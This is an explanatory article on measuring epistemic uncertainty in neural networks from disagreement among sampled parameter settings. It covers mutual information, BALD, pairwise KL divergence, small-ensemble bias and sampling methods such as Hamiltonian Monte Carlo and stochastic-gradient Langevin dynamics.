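# Disagreement Among Sampled Network Parameters as a Measure of Predictive Uncertainty

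## Many parameter settings that fit the same data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, combines it with the parameters through a series of layers, and produces a prediction. Training searches for parameter values that make the predictions match a set of examples with known answers. The examples rarely determine a single set of values. A large network has millions or billions of parameters, and a great many settings of them fit the same examples about equally well. On a new input, those settings may produce nearly the same prediction or very different ones. One way to measure uncertainty is therefore to sample several complete settings that fit the data, run the network with each on the new input, and use the disagreement among the predictions to judge how far to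 trust the result.

If you draw twenty or so smooth curves through the same five points on graph paper, the curves run close together near the points because each one has to pass through all of them. In a wide gap between two points, some curves arch while others sag, and beyond the last point they spread apart. From one curve alone, you couldn't tell which parts were determined by the points and which were arbitrary, but seeing all the curves together makes the difference clear.

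A single trained network represents a single curve. Most classifiers end with a step that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to 1 across a fixed list of labels, and the highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", the network still divides all the probability between them when given a photograph of a truck. Training penalizes wrong predictions on the training examples but barely constrains the scores elsewhere. In the most common kind of network, whose function consists of straight-line pieces, the gaps between the raw scores usually keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, so confidence climbs toward 100%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the harm this can cause: people may not question a wrong label given with 95% confidence, whereas a report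 of high uncertainty lets them step in before a decision is made.

### Prior, posterior and averaged prediction

Bayesian statistics supplies a weight for every parameter setting. Write θ for one complete setting and D for the training data. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over settings that the designer chooses before seeing the data. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the standard choice, a bell curve centered on zero for each parameter, which people favor largely because its mathematics is convenient. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the training answers if θ were the right setting. For a classifier, it is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

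$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over parameter settings given the data.

Small differences in fit can produce large differences in likelihood. Over 100 examples, a setting that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood about 130,000 times that of a setting that gives each one 0.8. But two settings that fit the training data equally well have the same likelihood, however differently they behave on other inputs, so their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. The behavior of the posterior far from the data therefore depends a good deal on the prior and the design of the network.

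Ordinary training keeps one setting, the one with the highest likelihood or, if training includes the usual penalty on large weights, the one at a peak of the posterior. A Bayesian prediction for a new input x uses all of them, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(\theta \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, \theta)\; d\theta$$

This is the averaged prediction, which Chang and many others call the Bayesian model average. The integral has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and nobody can compute it exactly except for the simplest models. The usual remedy is to draw S parameter samples, θ₁ to θ_S, from the posterior and take a plain mean:

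$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Each parameter sample is a complete network. If three samples give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the averaged prediction is 0.6. Three samples that all give 0.6 have the same average, so disagreement has to be measured separately. Methods for getting the samples range from slow, nearly exact sampling algorithms to the faster approximation of training the same network design several times from different random starts (a deep ensemble).

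The measure of uncertainty is the spread of the predictions, not the spread of the parameters. Two settings can be far apart in parameter space and still make identical predictions. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the function.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

If one coin has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses, and a second coin, never tossed, is known to have either two heads or two tails, the sensible prediction for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads. Every plausible model of the first coin gives heads a probability close to 0.5, whereas half of the plausible models of the second give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give 0. A single toss of the second coin would remove all doubt about it, but another thousand tosses of the first would not make its next result any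 more predictable.

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the right model were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. In a network that reads handwriting, a sloppy stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 produces mostly aleatoric uncertainty, while a character from an alphabet missing from the training data should produce mostly epistemic uncertainty. The averaged prediction mixes the two, which can cause problems when choosing examples to label. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that someone who chooses by total uncertainty will use the labeling budget on inputs that are noisy whatever the model learns.

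Disagreement among parameter samples is meant to isolate the epistemic part. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, a review of methods for settings where data are scarce, identify epistemic uncertainty with how much the sampled predictive distributions differ from one another. The most common measure is mutual information, which is zero when every sample gives the same distribution. As the training set grows, the posterior under suitable conditions narrows around the setting that best fits the true process, so the samples disagree less. Simeone and Romano caution that the measure is meaningful only if the prior and likelihood suit the real process, and neither is guaranteed to in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. For example, an outcome that looks random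 given a patient's age and weight may be predictable once the model also receives a blood test.

### How to check a measure of uncertainty

A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The usual score for classifiers, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 in which 75 of 100 predictions are right has a gap of 0.15. The score depends on the choice of bins. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. On a test with equal numbers of two labels, a model that always gives each label a 50% probability has no calibration error.

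A model can lose its calibration under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in the training data. For example, a network trained on daytime road scenes may have to work at night. Standard benchmarks create shift by applying corruptions such as blur or noise to test photographs at increasing severity. Gillis and Trappenberg, following a well-known 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, warn that calibration on familiar inputs is a weak predictor of behavior under shift.

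An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. A common test is to train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs, and then give it photographs of house numbers. None of the ten labels is correct for a house number, so the test can't measure accuracy. It instead checks whether an uncertainty score is higher for the house numbers than for new photographs from the ten classes.

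The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the usual summary of how well an uncertainty score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two house numbers, the positive cases, have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary test photographs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The house number has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the positive cases are wrong predictions instead, the AUROC measures how well the score picks out errors. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing, and a score with a high AUROC can still be very poorly calibrated. In tests on unfamiliar inputs, the standard baseline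 is the confidence of one ordinary network, which takes no extra computation. A method that needs several networks has to beat this baseline by enough to justify the computation they add.

### Sampling parameters and sampling answers

Sampling parameters is easy to confuse with the sampling a language model does when it writes, which is repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. A language model asked ten times to name a city in France may give answers such as Lyon, Paris, Nice and Lyon again. All the variation comes from p(y | x, θ) for a single fixed θ. The answers would still vary if someone knew for certain that this θ was the right setting, even though the epistemic uncertainty would then be zero because there would be no other setting to disagree with.

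Conversely, a model may give the same wrong date for an obscure battle ten times out of ten, while other parameter settings that fit the training text equally well give other dates. Questioning the one model repeatedly would never reveal that disagreement. To see both effects, one has to draw several parameter settings, sample several answers from each, and compare the variation within settings with the variation between them.

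Sampled answers can still be a helpful warning sign. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a method called semantic entropy, in which a program draws several answers to one question and groups those that imply each other and so share a meaning. It then computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups. Researchers have used this method to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It may work partly because a model's answers vary more where its training text was thin or contradictory. But Gillis and Trappenberg class it, along with other checks on the consistency of answers, as a heuristic, because it is supported by its correlation with errors and does not estimate anything about a posterior.

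### Origins

The Bayesian treatment of networks developed in the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on a network's parameters and outputs. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, published the same year, he argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior. He showed that an approximate average, which makes the most probable network's outputs less extreme, improved performance. MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Radford Neal at the University of Toronto instead sampled from it with a method from physics, then called hybrid Monte Carlo and now Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. His report *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* showed that this was feasible. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic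 Dynamics*, Neal applied the method to a toy problem of MacKay's, predicting the position of a robot arm from two inputs, with 200 training cases and a network of 16 hidden units. One of the inputs came from two separate ranges with a gap between them. A run took 500,000 passes over the data and about four hours. Neal discarded the first 250 networks and averaged the outputs of the other 250, which gave a slightly lower test error than any he got from conventional training. A plot showed the sampled networks' outputs scattering more widely outside the regions that had supplied training data, as in the graph-paper picture, but Neal did not measure whether the scatter matched the size of the errors. His thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied the approach to several real data sets.

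Disagreement also came to be used for choosing which examples to label. In 1992 the physicists Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed training an even number of models on the same data, each drawn at random from all the settings that fit it perfectly, and then asking for the label of an input that splits this committee in half. With a flat prior, those random draws are exact posterior samples. When the committee splits evenly, either answer rules out about half of the remaining settings and so gives close to one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can give. Their simplest example is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1. Questions at random positions increasingly fall outside the interval where the number can still be. All committee members agree there, so the answers add no information, and the error shrinks only as an inverse power of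 the number of questions. Questions that halve the interval bring it below a thousandth of its original length after ten answers. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast between slow and exponential improvement for the perceptron, a one-layer classifier. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that a committee of two is enough for exponential improvement as long as the information gained per question stays above some positive lower bound. Inputs that split the committee become rarer as learning goes on, so finding them takes longer. The analysis by Seung and colleagues also assumes that some setting of the model reproduces the true rule exactly and that the labels contain no noise, so labeling an input settles any disagreement about it.

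## How disagreement is turned into a number

Running the network on one input with each of S parameter samples gives S predictions, and a measure of disagreement turns them into a number. The simplest measures use only the label each network predicts. Others use the variance of the predictions or compare whole probability distributions. In the formulas below, p_s is the predictive distribution p(y | x, θ_s) of sample s, and p̄ is the average of these distributions.

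### Votes and variances

Write ŷ_s for the label with the highest probability under sample s. The share of pairs that choose different labels is

$$\frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{s<t} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_s \neq \hat y_t]$$

If four of five networks label a scan healthy and the fifth labels it diseased, 4 of the 10 pairs of networks disagree, so the score is 0.4. Vote entropy, a similar measure, is the entropy of the labels' shares of the vote. Both measures work even with models that output only a label. Their weakness, as Gillis and Trappenberg note of the pair count, is that all disagreements count equally. Two networks that give a label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as much as two that give it 0.99 and 0.01.

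When the prediction is a quantity such as a temperature, each network usually outputs a mean μ_s and a variance σ_s². The law of total variance then splits the variance of the averaged prediction exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \sigma_s^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} (\mu_s - \bar\mu)^2$$

The average of the networks' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the disagreement. Suppose three networks predict tomorrow's temperature with means of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each has a variance of 1. The aleatoric part is 1, the disagreement is about 2.7, and the total is about 3.7. The split also works for a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0. Sample s then has mean p_s and variance p_s(1 − p_s), so the disagreement is the variance of p_s across the samples.

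### Mutual information

Most work on classifiers uses entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a distribution p is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$$

It is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, which equals 0.693 nats. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

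$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p_s)$$

The first term is supposed to measure total uncertainty and the second its aleatoric part, which leaves the epistemic part as the difference.

Mutual information is also an average distance between the single predictions and the averaged one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

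which is zero only if p and q are the same. Averaging the divergence of each p_s from p̄ gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \sum_y p_s(y) \ln p_s(y) \;-\; \sum_y \Big[\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s(y)\Big] \ln \bar p(y)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the average entropy. The square bracket is p̄(y), so the second term, with its minus sign, is H(p̄). The two terms therefore add up to I.

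This second form can be read in terms of forecasting loss. KL(p ‖ q) is the average extra logarithmic loss from forecasting with q when outcomes follow p. If one of the samples is the right model but nobody knows which, mutual information is the expected extra loss from using the average prediction instead of the right sample's prediction.

Four samples that each give a probability of rain are enough to show how the measures differ. The last column shows the pairwise KL divergence. Entropies and divergences are in nats.

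| Probabilities of rain | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance of probabilities | Share of pairs that differ | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

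The averaged prediction is 0.5 in the first three rows, so its entropy is the same in all three. Mutual information is large only in the second row, where each network is confident but their predictions conflict. The share of differing pairs is the same in the second and third rows, although the networks in the third row hardly differ. In the last row every measure of disagreement is zero, even if the day turns out dry, because these measures do not detect a mistake that all the samples share. Some researchers instead compare the raw scores, which can still differ when the probabilities are all close to 1.

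### Choosing the next example to label

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned mutual information into a rule for choosing which example to label next. They began with the parameters. A label is useful if it narrows the posterior, so the best input is the one whose label should reduce the entropy of the posterior most:

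$$H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid D, x, y)\big]$$

Computing this directly is very hard, because a program would have to update the posterior for every candidate input and every possible label. With 10,000 candidates and ten labels, that makes 100,000 updates. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the parameters and the label, and mutual information is symmetric. The label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. The rule can therefore use predictions alone:

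$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \Big[ H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s) \Big]$$

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), named by Houlsby and colleagues, needs only the current posterior samples. It picks one example to label at a time because finding the best set is intractable in general.

Of the four rows in the table, BALD selects the second for labeling. A rule that maximizes total entropy ranks the first row equally, even though its label might not help distinguish between the models. Query by committee, the 1992 method, is a special case of BALD in which the models give only probabilities of 0 and 1, so their average entropy is zero.

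When some parameters matter less to the user, Houlsby and colleagues first average the predictions over those parameters and then compute the disagreement that remains among settings of the others.

A high BALD score still does not guarantee a better model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that mutual information only estimates how much predictive entropy would fall after unlimited further data, though people often read it as the actual amount. The estimate can be far off. If every sample gives rain a probability of 0.5 because none yet uses the barometer reading, the mutual information is zero, even though more data might bring the entropy down from 0.693 to nearly zero. The paper suggests treating BALD as an approximation of how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. That makes it useful for collecting data,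 but not ideal when only certain predictions matter, because a label can reduce uncertainty about parameters that have little effect on those predictions.

### The effect of few samples

Deep ensembles often have only five or ten members, which limits how large their mutual information can be. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sampled networks or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 classes, entropy can reach 6.9 nats, but the mutual information from five networks cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

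The estimate is also too low on average, well below the ceiling as well as near it. Suppose that half of the posterior gives rain a probability of 0.99 and the other half gives it 0.01, so that the exact mutual information is 0.637. Two random samples land on the same side half of the time and then show no disagreement. The expected estimate is therefore 0.319, half the true value. With four samples it is about 0.495. Christensen and colleagues give the general formula for independent samples:

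$$I_\infty - \mathbb{E}[I_S] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_S \,\|\, \bar p_\infty)\big]$$

Here p̄_∞ is the average over the whole posterior, p̄_S is the average over S samples, and I_∞ and I_S are the corresponding values of mutual information. A KL divergence is never negative, so the bias can only go in one direction. The average entropy has no such bias.

For small disagreements the bias is close to a constant factor. If all the predictions are near their average, mutual information is approximately

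$$I \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s(y))}{\bar p(y)}$$

and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives a formula of the same kind for large training sets. The variance of an average of S samples is 1/S of the variance of one sample, so the expected estimate is about (S − 1)/S of the true value. Five samples should then give about 89% of the value that ten give.

In three experiments from *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), using five sampled networks instead of ten lowered the mutual information but barely changed the average entropy. Two of the experiments trained ten networks and averaged the results over all groups of five. On images of handwritten digits reduced to a tenth of their resolution, where the networks were unsure and differed little, groups of five gave 88% of the mutual information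 that all ten gave. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, where the networks were confident, they gave 83%. The largest drop came from samples of a Laplace approximation, a bell curve fitted around one trained network, with 1% of the digits as training data. Five samples gave 76% of the value from ten.

Christensen and colleagues correct the bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical method that leaves out one sample at a time:

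$$I_{\text{corrected}} = S\, I_S - \frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i} I_{-i}$$

where I_{−i} is the mutual information without sample i. The correction needs no further runs of the networks. In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, average mutual information stayed mostly flat after the correction as the number of networks grew, except when there were fewer networks than classes. For a single input it can go badly wrong. In the second row of the table, it raises mutual information from 0.637 to about 0.80, more than the 0.693 that is possible with two labels. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable for small samples whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1.

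Using few samples also constrains how the total uncertainty can divide into its two parts. If four of five networks are certain of one label and the fifth gives 1% to another, the total entropy is 0.0144 nats, of which mutual information makes up only 0.0032, or 22%. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two labels, no other set of five predictions with that total entropy has a larger share. They conjecture a corresponding limit for more labels, which their simulations support. An input on which all the networks are very confident must therefore have more average entropy than mutual information, regardless of the posterior. A low ratio of epistemic to total uncertainty on such inputs may just reflect the size of the ensemble.

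### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues question whether mutual information measures ignorance at all, an objection that more samples would not resolve. One property they require of a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that it be greatest when the predictions are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, because statisticians often use a uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance. For a yes-or-no label, mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the predictions are exactly 0 and half exactly 1. They find this odd, because someone in that position knows that the outcome is certain one way or the other, and so is not completely ignorant. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict among predictions more than it measures ignorance.

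Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue the opposite in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. They imagine a machine with a button that always lights the same lamp, which is either red or green. Nobody has pressed the button yet, and one press would settle every later prediction. In their view, epistemic uncertainty should be greatest here, because the difference between the possible models' outputs matters for a prediction, not the number of models.

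Another property on Wimmer and colleagues' list supports this answer. It states that epistemic uncertainty should not fall when predictions move further apart while their average stays the same. Replacing each probability p in the uniform spread with 1, with a chance of p, or otherwise with 0 moves the predictions further apart, keeps their average at 0.5, and produces the case with only zeros and ones. A measure with this property therefore cannot rank the uniform spread above that case. The objection depends on a choice between two intuitions, and anyone who wants disagreement to mean conflict between predictions can accept how mutual information behaves.

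Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Predicted probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 give a mutual information of 0.04 bits. They report that shifting the range to 0.45–0.85, which keeps its width the same, raises this to 0.08 bits, but the integral comes to about 0.043, so the increase is small. It comes from the division by p̄(y) in the approximation above. A given gap between predictions counts for more near 0 or 1, where it changes the odds by a larger factor.

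Their criticism of the aleatoric term is harder to answer. The average entropy depends on how well the networks are trained, and poorly trained networks can give uncertain predictions for a perfectly clear image. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10 and measured entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average entropy on the test images was 0.71 with 1% of the training data and 0.05 with all of it. The test images were equally ambiguous throughout, so most of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty at 1% was reducible. Mutual information rose from 0.23 with 1% of the data to 0.33 with 2%, then fell to 0.07 with all of it. A measure of missing information should not rise when data is added. Networks that have learned very little may give similar, vague predictions from every random start, and disagreement then grows as their predictions become more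 confident.

Not all of Wimmer and colleagues' results count against the measure. When they shrank the handwritten digits to a twentieth of their resolution, average entropy rose to 0.76 while mutual information stayed below 0.01. They had expected mutual information to rise somewhat. But a few gray squares do not determine the digit, and more images of the same kind would not help much, so a low value for mutual information, the epistemic part, seems reasonable.

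Wimmer and colleagues question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

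### Pairwise comparisons

Schweighofer and colleagues locate the problem in the averaged prediction, which may match no plausible model. In the second row of the table the average is 0.5, although every sample gives either 0.99 or 0.01. They propose comparing the samples directly with one another, through the expected pairwise KL divergence:

$$K = \frac{1}{S^2} \sum_{s}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, p_t)$$

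The pairwise measure equals mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, which averages the divergence in the other direction, KL(p̄ ‖ p_s). In the second row, 2.25 is the sum of 0.64 and 1.61. The pairwise measure is therefore never smaller than mutual information. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if one network assigns zero probability to a label that another assigns a positive probability.

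The argument against the average is weaker if the average is also the forecast in use. Mutual information is then the expected extra loss from that forecast, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that the average is the truth. The pairwise measure is the expected extra loss from forecasting with a single randomly chosen sample instead.

Schweighofer and colleagues compared mutual information with the pairwise measure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One task was to detect photographs of objects from other classes. With dropout, which makes samples by switching off random units in one network, the pairwise measure raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, the two measures reached 0.717 and 0.718. Another task was to detect photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel. The separately trained ensemble did slightly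 better on this task with mutual information, at 0.890 against 0.880. Networks that differed only in their last layer gained most from the pairwise measure, rising from 0.694 to 0.813. Their average entropy alone reached 0.818, however, so most of that gain made up for how poorly mutual information did with such similar networks.

Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a more stable alternative, the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence, but do not claim that it detects unfamiliar inputs better. For each pair, it equals the mutual information computed from those two samples alone, so it cannot exceed one bit. For both pairwise measures, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. The computation is trivial for five networks but becomes substantial for hundreds of samples and thousands of classes.

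Later work places these measures in larger families. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, sort them by which model makes the prediction and which model stands in for the unknown true one. Either model can be one given network, the average over the posterior, or a random draw from it, which makes nine combinations. Comparing a random draw with the average gives mutual information, and comparing two random draws gives the pairwise KL divergence. They tested the combinations with three sampling methods on finding errors, abstaining from doubtful predictions and detecting unfamiliar images. The best measure depended on both the task and the sampling method. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *From Risk to Uncertainty*, derive both mutual information and the pairwise KL divergence from Bregman divergences, a broader class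 that also includes squared distance. Sale and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, compute uncertainty separately for each label.

### Scale and ranking

Many uses of disagreement depend only on how it ranks inputs. Switching from nats to bits, or dividing by the largest possible entropy, doesn't change the ranking. If the distance is squared, comparing predictions in pairs rather than with their average doesn't change it either, because the pairwise value is always twice the other.

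With KL divergence, that choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose four samples give one input probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another input 0.5, 0.999999, 0.999999 and 0.999999. Mutual information is higher for the first input, at 0.37 against 0.20. Pairwise KL divergence is higher for the second, at 1.30 against 0.88, because three networks give almost no probability to an outcome that the fourth gives a probability of 0.5. If those three networks' probabilities were ten times closer to 1, the pairwise KL divergence would rise by another 0.22, while mutual information would hardly change. Pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the two inputs in the same order as mutual information.

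Variance and mutual information can also rank inputs differently. If half of the samples give a probability of 0.6 and half give 0.4, the variance is 0.010 and the mutual information is 0.020. If half give 0.099 and half give 0.001, the variance is only 0.0024, but the mutual information is 0.033. The objection about shifted predictions therefore applies to rankings. The two measures are closer for numerical predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that they roughly correspond when each network's predictive distribution is close to a bell curve and the variances are about equal.

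The objection about the uniform spread also changes rankings, because it concerns which of two cases should rank higher. The objection to adding up the parts does not affect a ranking by mutual information, but it does affect what people can conclude from the average entropy, for example that more data would not help.

Using few samples shrinks all scores by about the same factor when disagreements are small. When they are large, the factor varies, and inputs can change places in the ranking. With five networks, one also cannot tell whether the posterior is split among 50 labels or 500, since the networks will probably predict five different labels in both cases. Even a uniform change of scale matters if the threshold is fixed. A hospital that refers every scan with a mutual information above 0.1 to a specialist would probably refer more scans after going from five networks to ten, even if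 the scans and the quality of the networks stayed the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest choosing among the measures by starting from a loss function, which specifies how bad each error is. If the loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the expected loss of the best forecast is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected loss of the best forecast is the entropy. In the example above, resolving the disagreement between 0.6 and 0.4 reduces expected squared error more than resolving the one between 0.099 and 0.001, but the order is reversed under logarithmic loss.

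## How parameter samples are drawn

Mutual information and the other measures of disagreement are calculated the same way however the parameter samples were drawn. With exact posterior samples, they estimate the uncertainty that remains given the prior and the data, but with other samples they may mostly reflect a dropout rate or learning rate that someone chose for a different purpose. Sampling methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need, and in whether they reach one region of good parameter settings or several. Two settings belong to the same region if a sampler can move between them without passing through settings that fit the data much worse.

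### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the method Neal used in the 1990s, produces a chain of parameter settings, each starting from the one before. It treats the current setting as the position of a ball on a frictionless surface whose height is

$$U(\theta) = -\ln p(D \mid \theta) - \ln p(\theta)$$

The surface is low where the posterior is high. For each new sample, the program first gives the ball a random push by drawing a momentum v, with one entry per parameter, from a standard bell curve. It then simulates the ball's motion in small "leapfrog" steps of size h:

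$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇U(θ), which ordinary training also uses, lists how fast the height changes with each parameter. After many leapfrog steps, the ball is far from where it started, and its position is the proposed next sample.

If the simulated motion were exact, the total energy H = U(θ) + ½|v|² would stay constant. Finite steps change it slightly, so the program accepts the proposal only with probability

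$$\min\big(1,\; e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}\big)$$

and otherwise repeats the old setting in the chain. A rise in energy of 0.2 gives an 82% chance of acceptance, and a rise of 5 gives less than 1%. Only differences in U matter, so the constant p(D), which nobody can compute, cancels out. Because of this correction, a long enough chain visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The remaining error comes from stopping too early.

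Stopping too early is hard to avoid because each leapfrog step needs the gradient over every training example, which takes about as much computation as an epoch (one full pass through the data) in ordinary training. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues took 60 million epochs on CIFAR-10. Prediction then requires running the network once for every sample kept.

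A chain also tends to stay in the region where it began. If it misses a region whose settings make different predictions, the samples disagree too little. Missing reorderings of the units in a layer is harmless, because all of them (roughly 21 trillion for a layer of 16 units) give the same predictions.

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested how often such chains work, using small fully connected networks on standard regression data. HMC with fixed settings produced a chain that predicted better than a linear model in only 1% of experiments. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that tunes its own step size and path length, did much better but became less reliable as the networks grew. With ReLU units, the most common kind, many chains got stuck near where they started. On one data set, averaging all the chains that beat the linear model gave a test error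 of 0.182, against 0.239 for an ensemble of 12 trained networks and 0.250 for a single random sample. Discarding the failed chains is sensible in practice, but the remaining draws are no longer a plain sample from the posterior. To address these failures, Sommer and colleagues started each chain from a separately trained network.

### Samplers that use minibatches

Ordinary training avoids the cost of full passes by estimating the gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the data. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, adds noise to such a training step:

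$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tfrac{h}{2}\,\hat g + \sqrt{h}\;\xi$$

Here ĝ is the minibatch estimate of ∇U, scaled up to the full data set, and ξ is noise drawn anew at each step from a standard normal distribution. The noise keeps the parameters from settling near a local minimum of U. When the steps are very small, the time the parameters spend in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. Stochastic-gradient HMC also uses momentum, and adds friction to remove the energy that the minibatch noise introduces.

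Each update takes about as much computation as a training step, but the samples come from a distorted posterior. Finite steps introduce an error, and most programs omit the accept-or-reject stage that would correct it, because computing the energy requires the whole data set. Minibatch noise adds further error. Its variance per step is proportional to the square of the step size h, while that of the deliberately added noise is proportional to h, so smaller steps reduce its share of the total noise. The chain then needs more steps to explore the posterior.

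*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that Langevin dynamics converges in principle to exact posterior samples if the accept-or-reject correction is restored. The correction can require a lot of computation, though. When Paulin and colleagues added it to a minibatch version of HMC, on a simple one-layer classifier of clothing images, they needed steps 100 times smaller to get essentially the same calibration as their uncorrected sampler.

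That sampler also reduces the error by splitting the data into minibatches and going through them in order, then in reverse, so that some of the errors cancel. Halving the step size then cuts the bias to about a quarter, whereas with independently drawn minibatches it only halves. Paulin and colleagues prove this for a surface with a single bowl-shaped valley. Neural networks don't have such a surface, so the experiments add a penalty that holds the parameters near one trained solution. The samples therefore come from the posterior multiplied by a bell curve around that solution, which Paulin and colleagues acknowledge can be far from the full posterior.

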